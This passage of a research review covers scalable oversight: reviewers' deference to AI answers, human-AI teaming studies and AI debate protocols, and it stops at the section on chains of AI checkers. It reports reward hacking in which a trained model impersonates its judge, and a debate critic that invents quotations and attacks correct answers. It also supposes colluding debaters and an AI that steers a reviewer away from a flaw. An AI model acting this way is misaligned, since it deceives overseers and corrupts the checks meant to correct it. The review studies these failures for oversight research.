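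Human review therefore tends to weaken gradually. The engineers could probably understand any one of the changes in a month, but they don't have a month for each. They can spend longer on code that handles passwords and skim the rest, but this helps only if the dangerous flaw is where they expect it. Slow review also delays the agent's work when it has to wait for approval.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) show in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that a time limit can greatly lower people's accuracy. They gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a short story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Individuals got 49 percent right, and pooling the answers of four people raised this only to 50 percent. The published figure for people without a time limit is about 94 percent.

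### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable model. They chose questions on which the model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts, and let participants question the model however they liked. On the timed stories, people alone scored 49 percent, the best version of the model 67 percent, and people using the model 77 percent. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the scores were 57, 66 and 75 percent.

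The participants described questioning the model in a way that sounds like skilled cross-examination. They asked it for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and they presented each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a less encouraging pattern on the exam questions. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest when participants asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The evidence is indirect, since people probably ask more about hard questions and would get more of those wrong anyway. The pattern did not appear with the stories, where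 nobody knew the answers beforehand and participants could search the text for the passages the model cited.

Deferring in this way can produce high scores without any checking. Suppose a person answers 100 two-option questions, knowing the answers to 40 and guessing the other 60, while a model gets 80 percent right in both groups.

| Expected right answers | 40 questions the person knows | 60 questions the person does not know | Total |
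|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Model alone | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Person who defers when unsure | 40 | 48 | 88 |

The pair scores higher than either the person or the model alone, but the person caught none of the model's 12 errors on the 60 unfamiliar questions. The eight errors she corrected were on questions she could have answered without the model. If the questions become so hard that she knows none of the answers, the pair will score the same as the model alone.

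### Researching an answer one has already seen

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine (mainly surgery) and Lojban, an invented language.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 75 percent. People who questioned it freely scored 69 percent, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Another group first read the model's arguments for both options, in effect a one-turn debate. They scored 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

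In the longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants were right 55 percent of the time without help, little better than guessing. After talking to the model, they put the probability that its original answer was right at 81 percent on average, up from 53 percent. The odds they gave that answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so the conversations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, reading arguments for both options also improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

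Participants overcame a wrong original answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when they asked. In 40, they noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the right answer together from several of them. A consistently wrong model would have given them fewer contradictions to notice.

The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online without other AI systems. They knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one Lojban example, GPT-4 chose between two translations of "cry" on the grounds that one of the words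 meant "scream", and its guidance was to look up both words.

GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. Participants scored 74 percent without the guidance and 73 percent with it. Averaged on a log-odds scale, their final confidence in the correct option was about 79 percent without the guidance and 76 percent with it. When GPT-4 was wrong, the research made both groups more confident in its answer.

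Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant, who could not work out a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

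A reviewer who researches an answer and finds nothing against it can reasonably become more confident in it, but how much more depends on how likely her research was to expose a mistake. Suppose she starts out 75 percent sure that the model is right, and that research never turns up anything against a right answer. If her research would expose a wrong answer eight times in ten, finding no objection should make her about 94 percent sure. If it would do so only once in ten, she should be about 77 percent sure. The danger is that she gives the weaker search as much weight as the stronger one. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39 percent of its research suggestions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

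Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50 and 58 percent. Seeing the answer may have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own. The group of ten was too small to settle this, and it was not part of the randomised experiment.

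The experiments used lay people, two-option questions and models that are now very old. A current system would probably give better research guidance, but its mistakes would also be harder to find. Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. The second wave of freelancers scored only 74 to 75 percent even though they earned a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer, so lack of effort is not an obvious explanation.

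### When a person improves on the system alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI system at a task, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy and the system with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the system 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro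 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the machine. If so, human review adds least on tasks that the system does better than people, which are the tasks where overseers most want it.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this picture is too gloomy because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When people saw the system's explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the combination tended to do better, though the estimate is uncertain and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Feedback also requires someone who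 knows the right answer. The laboratory can give feedback on past analyses it has since confirmed or refuted, but it can hardly do so for advice about a successor it has not built.

Help from a model can also make people less accurate on the questions the model gets wrong, even when their overall accuracy barely changes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on nearly 4,000 questions related to safety, such as whether an AI system was lying or an agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people, voting without assistance, were right 62.5 percent of the time. When a model supplied up to three candidate answers with reasons, they were right 61.7 percent of the time. But on the questions the model alone got wrong, people's accuracy was 37 percent without assistance and 21 percent with it.

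This trade-off is bad for oversight, because the reviewer's job is to correct the model's errors. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the difference. Still, it fits a Google DeepMind researcher's warning in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that an AI fact-checking assistant can raise people's overall accuracy while making them less accurate than they would be alone whenever the assistant is wrong.

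### Reasoning on display

Many AI systems show some of the reasoning that comes before an answer, or a summary of it, though this text may not reflect how the system reached the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that such text encourages deference. They reason that a sentence like "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" makes a system look like a careful thinker, and that people hand difficult judgements to those who seem to think better than they do. They do not test this experimentally or claim that displayed reasoning must increase deference.

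Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect on people with a high-school education, using science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half of the AI answers were wrong. From the reported accuracy figures, one can work out how often each group accepted right and wrong answers:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
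|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning is persuasive but not informative. Their figures are more favourable than that, since displaying the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. Showing an argument for the AI's answer misled people more, and only showing arguments for and against it made them noticeably less likely to accept a wrong answer. With 25 people in each group, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

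Other studies also support giving people material for a judgement rather than a verdict. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI help to report illegal online content. AI errors reduced their accuracy less when the AI set out considerations for them to weigh than when it recommended an answer and explained it. Near misses did the most harm. But when the AI was right, people decided faster with the recommendation, so an organisation short of reviewing time has a reason to choose the riskier design. Doubt alone may not make people rely on AI less. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked each claim to its evidence lowered people's trust in the AI's answers without measurably changing how much they relied on them.

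### Where human review worked

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social science studies. When the agents worked alone, 72 of 100 studies contained a critical failure, such as invented references or a design that could not support the conclusion. In a second version, fixed computer code handled the data and statistics, and a human researcher had to approve the question, the method and the publication. With these changes, the number fell to 16 of 100. Three experts judged the studies without knowing which version had produced them.

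One study compared rural people with city dwellers to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. This method works only if the two groups had similar trends before the scheme began, and a standard statistical test showed that they did not. In early drafts, the AI played this down. The researcher refused to approve the study for publication. Code that people could check in advance had already exposed the flaw, but the researcher still had to know how serious it was.

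People's contribution to the improvement is less certain. In a smaller experiment with 20 studies per version, removing human approval raised failures from 4 to 7 when fixed code did the calculations, and from 9 to 14 when it did not. Zhu and colleagues also counted a refusal to publish as a success. This makes sense if the aim is to stop bad research, but it means that a reviewer who refused everything would have had no failures.

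Reviewers can also improve. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) follows people who reviewed AI agents and whose reviews were audited. Over four and a half months, their net rate of detecting faults rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on each of four kinds of judgement. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument about feedback, and auditing again requires people who can recognise the faults.

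### Losing the ability to review

The laboratory's statistician can question the agent's analysis partly because she spent years doing such analyses herself. Her successor may have delegated them to an AI system since university. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, uses the example of mathematics teaching to argue that people who delegate too early may never become competent enough to check the work. A student who has never constructed a proof will struggle to find the errors in someone else's. Osano's remedy is "construct before you delegate", with students delegating only as much as they can independently verify.

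People once had similar fears about calculators, but on balance calculators did not ruin mathematical education. Osano replies that students learned the basics first, and that calculators could not take over the rest of the subject because they cannot set up a problem or write a proof. An AI system can attempt all of these tasks, and its mistakes may look as fluent as its correct work.

Osano argues for this but doesn't measure it, and leaves open whether people must do a kind of work before they can judge it. Music critics, for example, can judge a concerto without being able to play it. But if Osano is right, the harm will arrive slowly, because experienced reviewers will keep the process working for years while the laboratory trains few people who could replace them.

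### Knowing when one does not know

A reviewer who recognises that she can't judge a question can say so, and the laboratory can find an expert or treat the work as unchecked. If she wrongly thinks she has understood it, the laboratory gets an approval that looks like any other.

People's confidence is an imperfect guide to which of these has happened. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the pooled answers of people using the model reached the highest level of confidence, 99 percent, on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. Using the model made people's confidence less accurate on the exam questions but more accurate on the timed stories, where they could compare its claims with the text.

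Shi and colleagues tried to make use of the different mistakes that people and models make. The model alone was 65 percent accurate. Accuracy would have reached 78 percent if they could have chosen the right answer whenever either the model or the unassisted people had it. They tested rules for deciding whether to believe the people or the model in 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than if they had always relied on the better of the two. One difficulty was that agreement among the human reviewers was only a weak sign that they were right. When a right group answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the right one had stronger agreement about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

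A laboratory can test its reviewers by planting errors in the work they receive. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They often noticed a problem without changing their rating, so the laboratory should check whether reviewers act on the problems they notice, as well as whether they notice them. Such tests cover only errors that somebody knows how to plant. For mistakes that nobody at the laboratory would recognise, it still has to trust its reviewers to realise that they lack the expertise to judge the work.

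## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

People can often recognise an error they would not have found themselves. A statistician who missed a flaw in the agent's analysis may see it at once when a colleague points to the right line. In debate, a second AI system takes the colleague's place. The first system, the proposer, defends a claim, and the second, the opponent, tries to show that the claim is false. A weaker judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI system, decides who wins.

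Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Training would reward the winning debater. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, the debaters should learn to tell the truth.

### Narrowing a dispute

A small decision can settle a large question because the two sides narrow their disagreement as they go:

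1. The proposer answers the question and splits its case into sub-claims that would together establish the answer.
2. The opponent picks one sub-claim to dispute.
3. The proposer splits that sub-claim into smaller ones, and the opponent picks again.
4. Once the disputed piece is small enough, the judge decides it, and whoever is right about that piece wins the debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for a software change. The opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The opponent disputes a single step, which calls a library function, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge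 can then look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

The version number is evidence about the whole change only because the opponent chose to dispute it. An able opponent attacks the weakest point it can find, so if that point holds up, the proposer's other points are probably sound too. If the opponent chose badly, the judge could decide correctly and still learn almost nothing about the code.

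Chess illustrates how much a weak judge could verify in theory. Suppose the proposer claims that White can force checkmate within 30 moves. Nobody could check every line of play. In a debate, the proposer plays White, the opponent plays Black, and the judge only has to see whether the final position is checkmate. If both sides play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. By a similar argument, Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick calculations can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect, and concludes that even complex tasks need very few human judgments.

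### Obfuscated arguments

Real AI systems are imperfect players with limited computing power, and some false arguments are easy to produce but very hard to refute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The problem had arisen in practice, without anyone designing an example to show it.

For example, suppose the proposer claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The proposer splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know from a quick test, which doesn't find factors, that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But to say which one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and that may be far beyond its computing power. It can only guess a range, and it will probably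 lose.

The judge could run the quick test too in this example, but many real questions have no such test. The judge can't side with an opponent just for saying that the argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about any sound argument.

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making the proposer write out its complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. For the software change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The opponent can then point directly to a faulty step, but the debate loses much of its appeal, which was that nobody had to write out the whole argument.

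### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, lets the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. The opponent gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The proposer then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the final round, human judgment decides whether the sub-claim is true, and the proposer gains or loses according to how far off the probability was and whether the proposer was right about the direction of the error.

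Suppose an argument's main claim requires all ten of its sub-claims to be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. The opponent can reject the main claim outright and give each sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If the proposer picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The proposer knows no more than the opponent about where the flaw is, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

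This protection has a drawback for honest proposers. An opponent can defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims if the conclusion is sensitive to small changes in all of them. The theorem therefore guarantees an honest proposer a win only if it can find a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety.

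The theorem has other limits. It protects against dishonest proposers on average over many questions, so it allows some false claims through. The opponent's winning strategy also depends on the proposer's, which makes it harder to find by training. And the computing power that the proof allows the opponent includes a factor that grows eightfold with every extra sub-claim, reaching about a billion for ten. (The first version of the paper also defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.)

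### How sensitive an argument can be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler rule. In its example, an AI agent is doing social science research, and its analysis depends on a statistical assumption. The judge would accept the assumption if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject were correct and supported it.

The proposer says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If a majority does not, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of the proposer's 66 entries must be false. An opponent who doesn't know which entries are false can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of hitting a false one. The same holds for any large number of papers. If the proposer claims two thirds when the truth is no more than half, at least one sixth of all the entries are false,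 which is a quarter of the two thirds claimed.

Now suppose the proposer says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false entry would overturn the conclusion, and checking one entry at random would find it only once in 50 tries. Under the new rule, the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses at once. If a person has to make a rough judgment about each paper, a conclusion that depends on all 50 judgments being right doesn't deserve much confidence, though the rule may seem harsh on a proposer that has counted correctly.

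Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number, ρ (rho). A set of the proposer's answers to the sub-claims is critical if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. The opponent gives each answer a weight of zero or more, keeping the total as small as possible while giving every critical set a combined weight of at least 1. That smallest total is ρ. For the 66 papers, any 17 form a critical set, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

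The opponent then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the proposer's conclusion is false, its false answers must form a critical set, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their combined weight is therefore at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the opponent picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

| Argument | ρ | Chance that one pick finds a false answer, if the conclusion is false |
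|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 | at least 2% |
| A deduction with 20 steps, all necessary | 20 | at least 5% |

The weights need not be equal. Suppose the conclusion also requires the agent's data to be genuine. That answer alone can overturn the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, while each paper keeps its weight of 1/17. The opponent should then question the data about 20 percent of the time and any particular paper about 1 percent of the time.

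The judge may also find it too hard to tell whether a paper is correct, in which case the proposer has to split that question further. If the debate goes through d levels and the sensitivity is at most ρ at each, a false claim leads to a false piece at the bottom with a probability of at least ρ^−d. When ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this comes to 1 in 64. The debaters can repeat the debate with fresh random picks, and 191 runs give a 95 percent chance of catching the falsehood at least once. If every claim split into 99 others, the complete argument would have 970,299 pieces at the bottom, so 191 judgments are far fewer than the judge would need to check them all.

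Whatever the other side does, an honest proposer with a suitable argument wins every run, and an honest opponent has at least its 1 in 64 chance in every run. This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for each question separately and neither side has to adapt its strategy to the other's.

A proposer can't avoid the limit by splitting a sensitive argument into more levels. A deduction of 1,024 necessary steps can be repeatedly split in half, with a sensitivity of only 2 at each level. But this takes ten levels, and their sensitivities multiply to 1,024, so finding a single false step takes about as much work as before. This kind of debate suits conclusions that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence, while long chains of strict reasoning are better left to a proof checker, which reads every step.

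Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. A checker that must be right at least 95 percent of the time needs at least 0.9 times ρ to the power d judgments, or 58 in the example with ρ of 4 and three levels. The bound assumes that the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level and that all the pieces at the bottom are different. It applies even to a checker that can see the whole argument and has an honest opponent's help. Computer scientists have avoided similar limits for ordinary calculations by using details of how the calculation works. Doing the same here would require being able to "read the code" of human judgment, which Li and colleagues think implausible.

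### Judges who make mistakes

The theorem treats the judge's verdict on each small piece as correct by definition. Suppose instead that a person misjudges one piece in 100, at random. An honest proposer who must win all 191 runs would then have a 15 percent chance of doing so. The laboratory could allow a few losses, but an honest proposer would lose about two runs on average and a dishonest one might lose only about five, so it would take many more runs to tell them apart reliably. If the person makes the same mistake every time, more runs won't help.

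*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds such mistakes into its theory. A person questions a single AI system about a claim, with no opposing system, and checks its replies. The setup is much like the interactive proofs which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The person sets limits on the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one.

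Suppose a person wants to check an AI system's multiplication of two large matrices (tables of numbers). A well-known random test takes much less work than redoing the multiplication and catches a wrong result at least half the time. If the person carries out the test correctly 99 times in 100, a wrong result has at most a 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 chance of passing each time. The person starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by 0.505 after each pass, and rejects the result if it fails once. To keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below 5 percent, the person accepts only when the score reaches 20, which takes five passes.

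A correct result also has to pass all five tests. If the AI system always supplies what the person asks for and the person carries out each test correctly 99 percent of the time, a correct result will pass at least 95 percent of the time, since 0.99 to the fifth power is 0.951. If the person carries out each test correctly only 90 percent of the time, the review needs six tests, and the guarantee for a correct result drops to 53 percent. When a single failure means rejection, adding tests protects better against wrong results but gives correct ones more chances to fail, so a reviewer can't make up for carelessness by checking more.

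Zhang and colleagues also discuss a conference schedule in which no speaker or room may have two sessions at once. If the schedule has to meet 200 such requirements and violates one, an organiser who checks one at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict. Even an organiser who never made a mistake would need 598 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent, so checking all 200 requirements once would be quicker. As with the 50 papers, a single hidden fault can make the whole claim false.

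The organiser may reasonably prefer to ask about sessions that look suspicious, but a clever AI system might steer the conversation away from the conflict, so these questions are not guaranteed to provide useful evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing them with random checks and counting only the protection from the random checks. They did not test the method on people. In simulations where a second AI system played the reviewer, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

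### Experiments with people and models as judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, as did Recchia and colleagues' one-turn debates. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the experiments with encouraging results withheld reference material from the judge. For example, the debaters could quote from a story that the judge was not allowed to read. Such experiments show that debaters can reveal useful evidence, but an overseer of capable AI systems often has all the evidence and can't tell what it means.

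In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no hidden material. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Participants picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people took part.

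In the basic version of the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.61 percent, a gain that would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028). When a single AI system argued for one of the statements and answered questions about it, accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 percent. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs and that listening to one advocate does not.

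The result is encouraging but modest. After the debate, people still answered about 42 percent of the questions wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The groups in the other four versions started at 50 to 52 percent accuracy, so the gain may partly reflect an unusually low starting point. One of these groups also improved after reading a debate, from 52 to 63 percent, but this could be due to chance (p = .118). Discussing the debate together afterwards made no difference to that group's accuracy.

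Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned, by having another group read a debate and then answer a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy was 58.43 percent, compared with 50.56 percent beforehand, but the result is compatible with guessing (p = 1.0), so the study doesn't establish that the benefit carries over.

Among people who read a debate on the question they were asked, those who were at least 85 percent confident afterward were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the whole group. Their verdicts made up about a quarter of the total. An overseer could accept only these confident verdicts and treat the rest as undecided. Pooling independent judgments and giving more weight to confident people also raised accuracy, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

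The results for AI judges varied by model. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which may be due to chance, and that of Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The contrast in the paper's title is therefore slightly oversimplified. The stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers before the debate, so it had far fewer errors to correct than it did with human judges.

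*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers evidence on when debate helps an AI judge. The study examined whether the judge's verdicts would be good enough to use as rewards in training. It used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. In one condition, the judge heard only the proposer's defence of its answer. In the other, it also heard from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

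The experiment used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater (the critic) and a weaker judge. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from the critic. For one OpenAI model, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent.

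According to Elasky and colleagues, these judges summarised the critic's objections as if they were testimony, when they should have verified them. Many of the human reviewers in the last section seem to have treated a model's answers in much the same way. Because there are only five pairs and the two conditions always occur together, it isn't possible to say which condition matters more.

In these experiments, a single critique gave the judge all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. But in the theorems, debate works by repeatedly narrowing the disagreement. The experiments therefore mainly show the value of a second opinion, and leave open whether the full method would work.

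Judges may also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges explained their verdicts in their own words. In 196 of these cases, one debater had used an argument designed to exploit a cognitive bias, and judges sided with that debater in 121 of them (62 percent). No kind of evidence that judges said they relied on protected them from the bias.

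### Training on the judge's verdicts

A judge's errors are easier to exploit in training than in a single debate, because over thousands of attempts an AI system can learn which wrong answers the judge rewards and produce more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tests whether debate makes it harder in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the rewards.

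The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. In the ordinary version of the training, the model wrote a solution and got a higher reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, a critic then argued against the solution and gained whatever reward the proposer lost. The same model acted as both proposer and critic.

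Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat. It inserted text in which it posed as the judge, adopted an authoritative tone or declared that the problem was flawed. About 30 percent of the way through training, around 90 percent of its solutions contained this kind of impersonation. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the model was trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because in real use nobody would have the correct answers needed to decide when to stop training.

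The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also keeps a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. The critic was told to admit when a solution was correct, but it eventually learned to attack anyway because the rewards favoured attack. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

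Proving that honesty is the best strategy is not enough, because training also has to find that strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically, using debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from verdicts. For some problems, competing debaters can never learn to give correct answers, while cooperating debaters can learn to with only a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary training. An ordinary learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels, but for some problems in debate, each wrong verdict leads to many mistakes and the error rate never falls that far. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real training resembles them.

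Kenton and colleagues' result is good evidence that debate can help in mathematics, where the judge can recognise a definite answer. It is weaker evidence that debate helps with tasks such as advising the laboratory, where a persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using debate or similar methods in production.

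### What a debate leaves to trust

A laboratory that accepts a claim because it survived a debate doesn't have to take the proposer's word for it, but it still relies on the judge to decide the small pieces correctly, on training to have made the debaters argue honestly, and on the rule that combines the sub-claims. In the example of the 99 papers, the debaters argue about individual papers, but the rule that the majority decides is fixed before they start. If journals mostly publish positive results, the majority may be wrong even though the proposer has described every paper accurately. Someone who understands the field has to choose the rule, just as someone has to write the specification for a formal proof.

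Most forms of debate depend on an opponent that can find flaws and will expose them. Two copies of one model may overlook the same flaw. If they shared an aim unknown to the laboratory, the opponent might dispute only harmless points. Li and colleagues' protocol requires less of the opponent, though they do not stress this advantage. The opponent only has to calculate the weights and make a random pick. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary computer program could do both, so the laboratory would not need to trust a second AI system.

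Debate also works only if disputes end in a question the judge can decide. Lechner and colleagues suggest that AI systems may surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people don't know than by performing longer calculations. If a dispute depends on such a fact, splitting the claim into smaller pieces may never produce one that a person can judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not address which true claims the debaters chose to present or how they framed them.

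The agent's advice on training a successor may be a poor subject for debate for another reason. One well-supported example of dangerous behaviour, which a judge could examine, could be enough to show that the successor would be dangerous. But if the agent says that the successor would be safe, it is claiming that nothing will go seriously wrong in any of a great many situations. A single exception would make that claim false, so the argument for it is about as sensitive to error as an argument can be. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the opponent could object at once, and the laboratory would have to reject the claim even if it were true. To do better, the agent would need an argument for safety that still holds when several of its parts are wrong, and no theorem guarantees that one exists.

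## Chains of AI checkers and the errors they share

Debate is meant to let a weak judge oversee a much stronger system. Another proposal uses a chain of AI systems, each overseeing one only somewhat stronger than itself. The first is weak enough for people to check and trust. The laboratory might use its current research agent to oversee that agent's successor, and later use the successor to oversee a system whose work no person could follow. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would succeed.

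### Oversight as a contest

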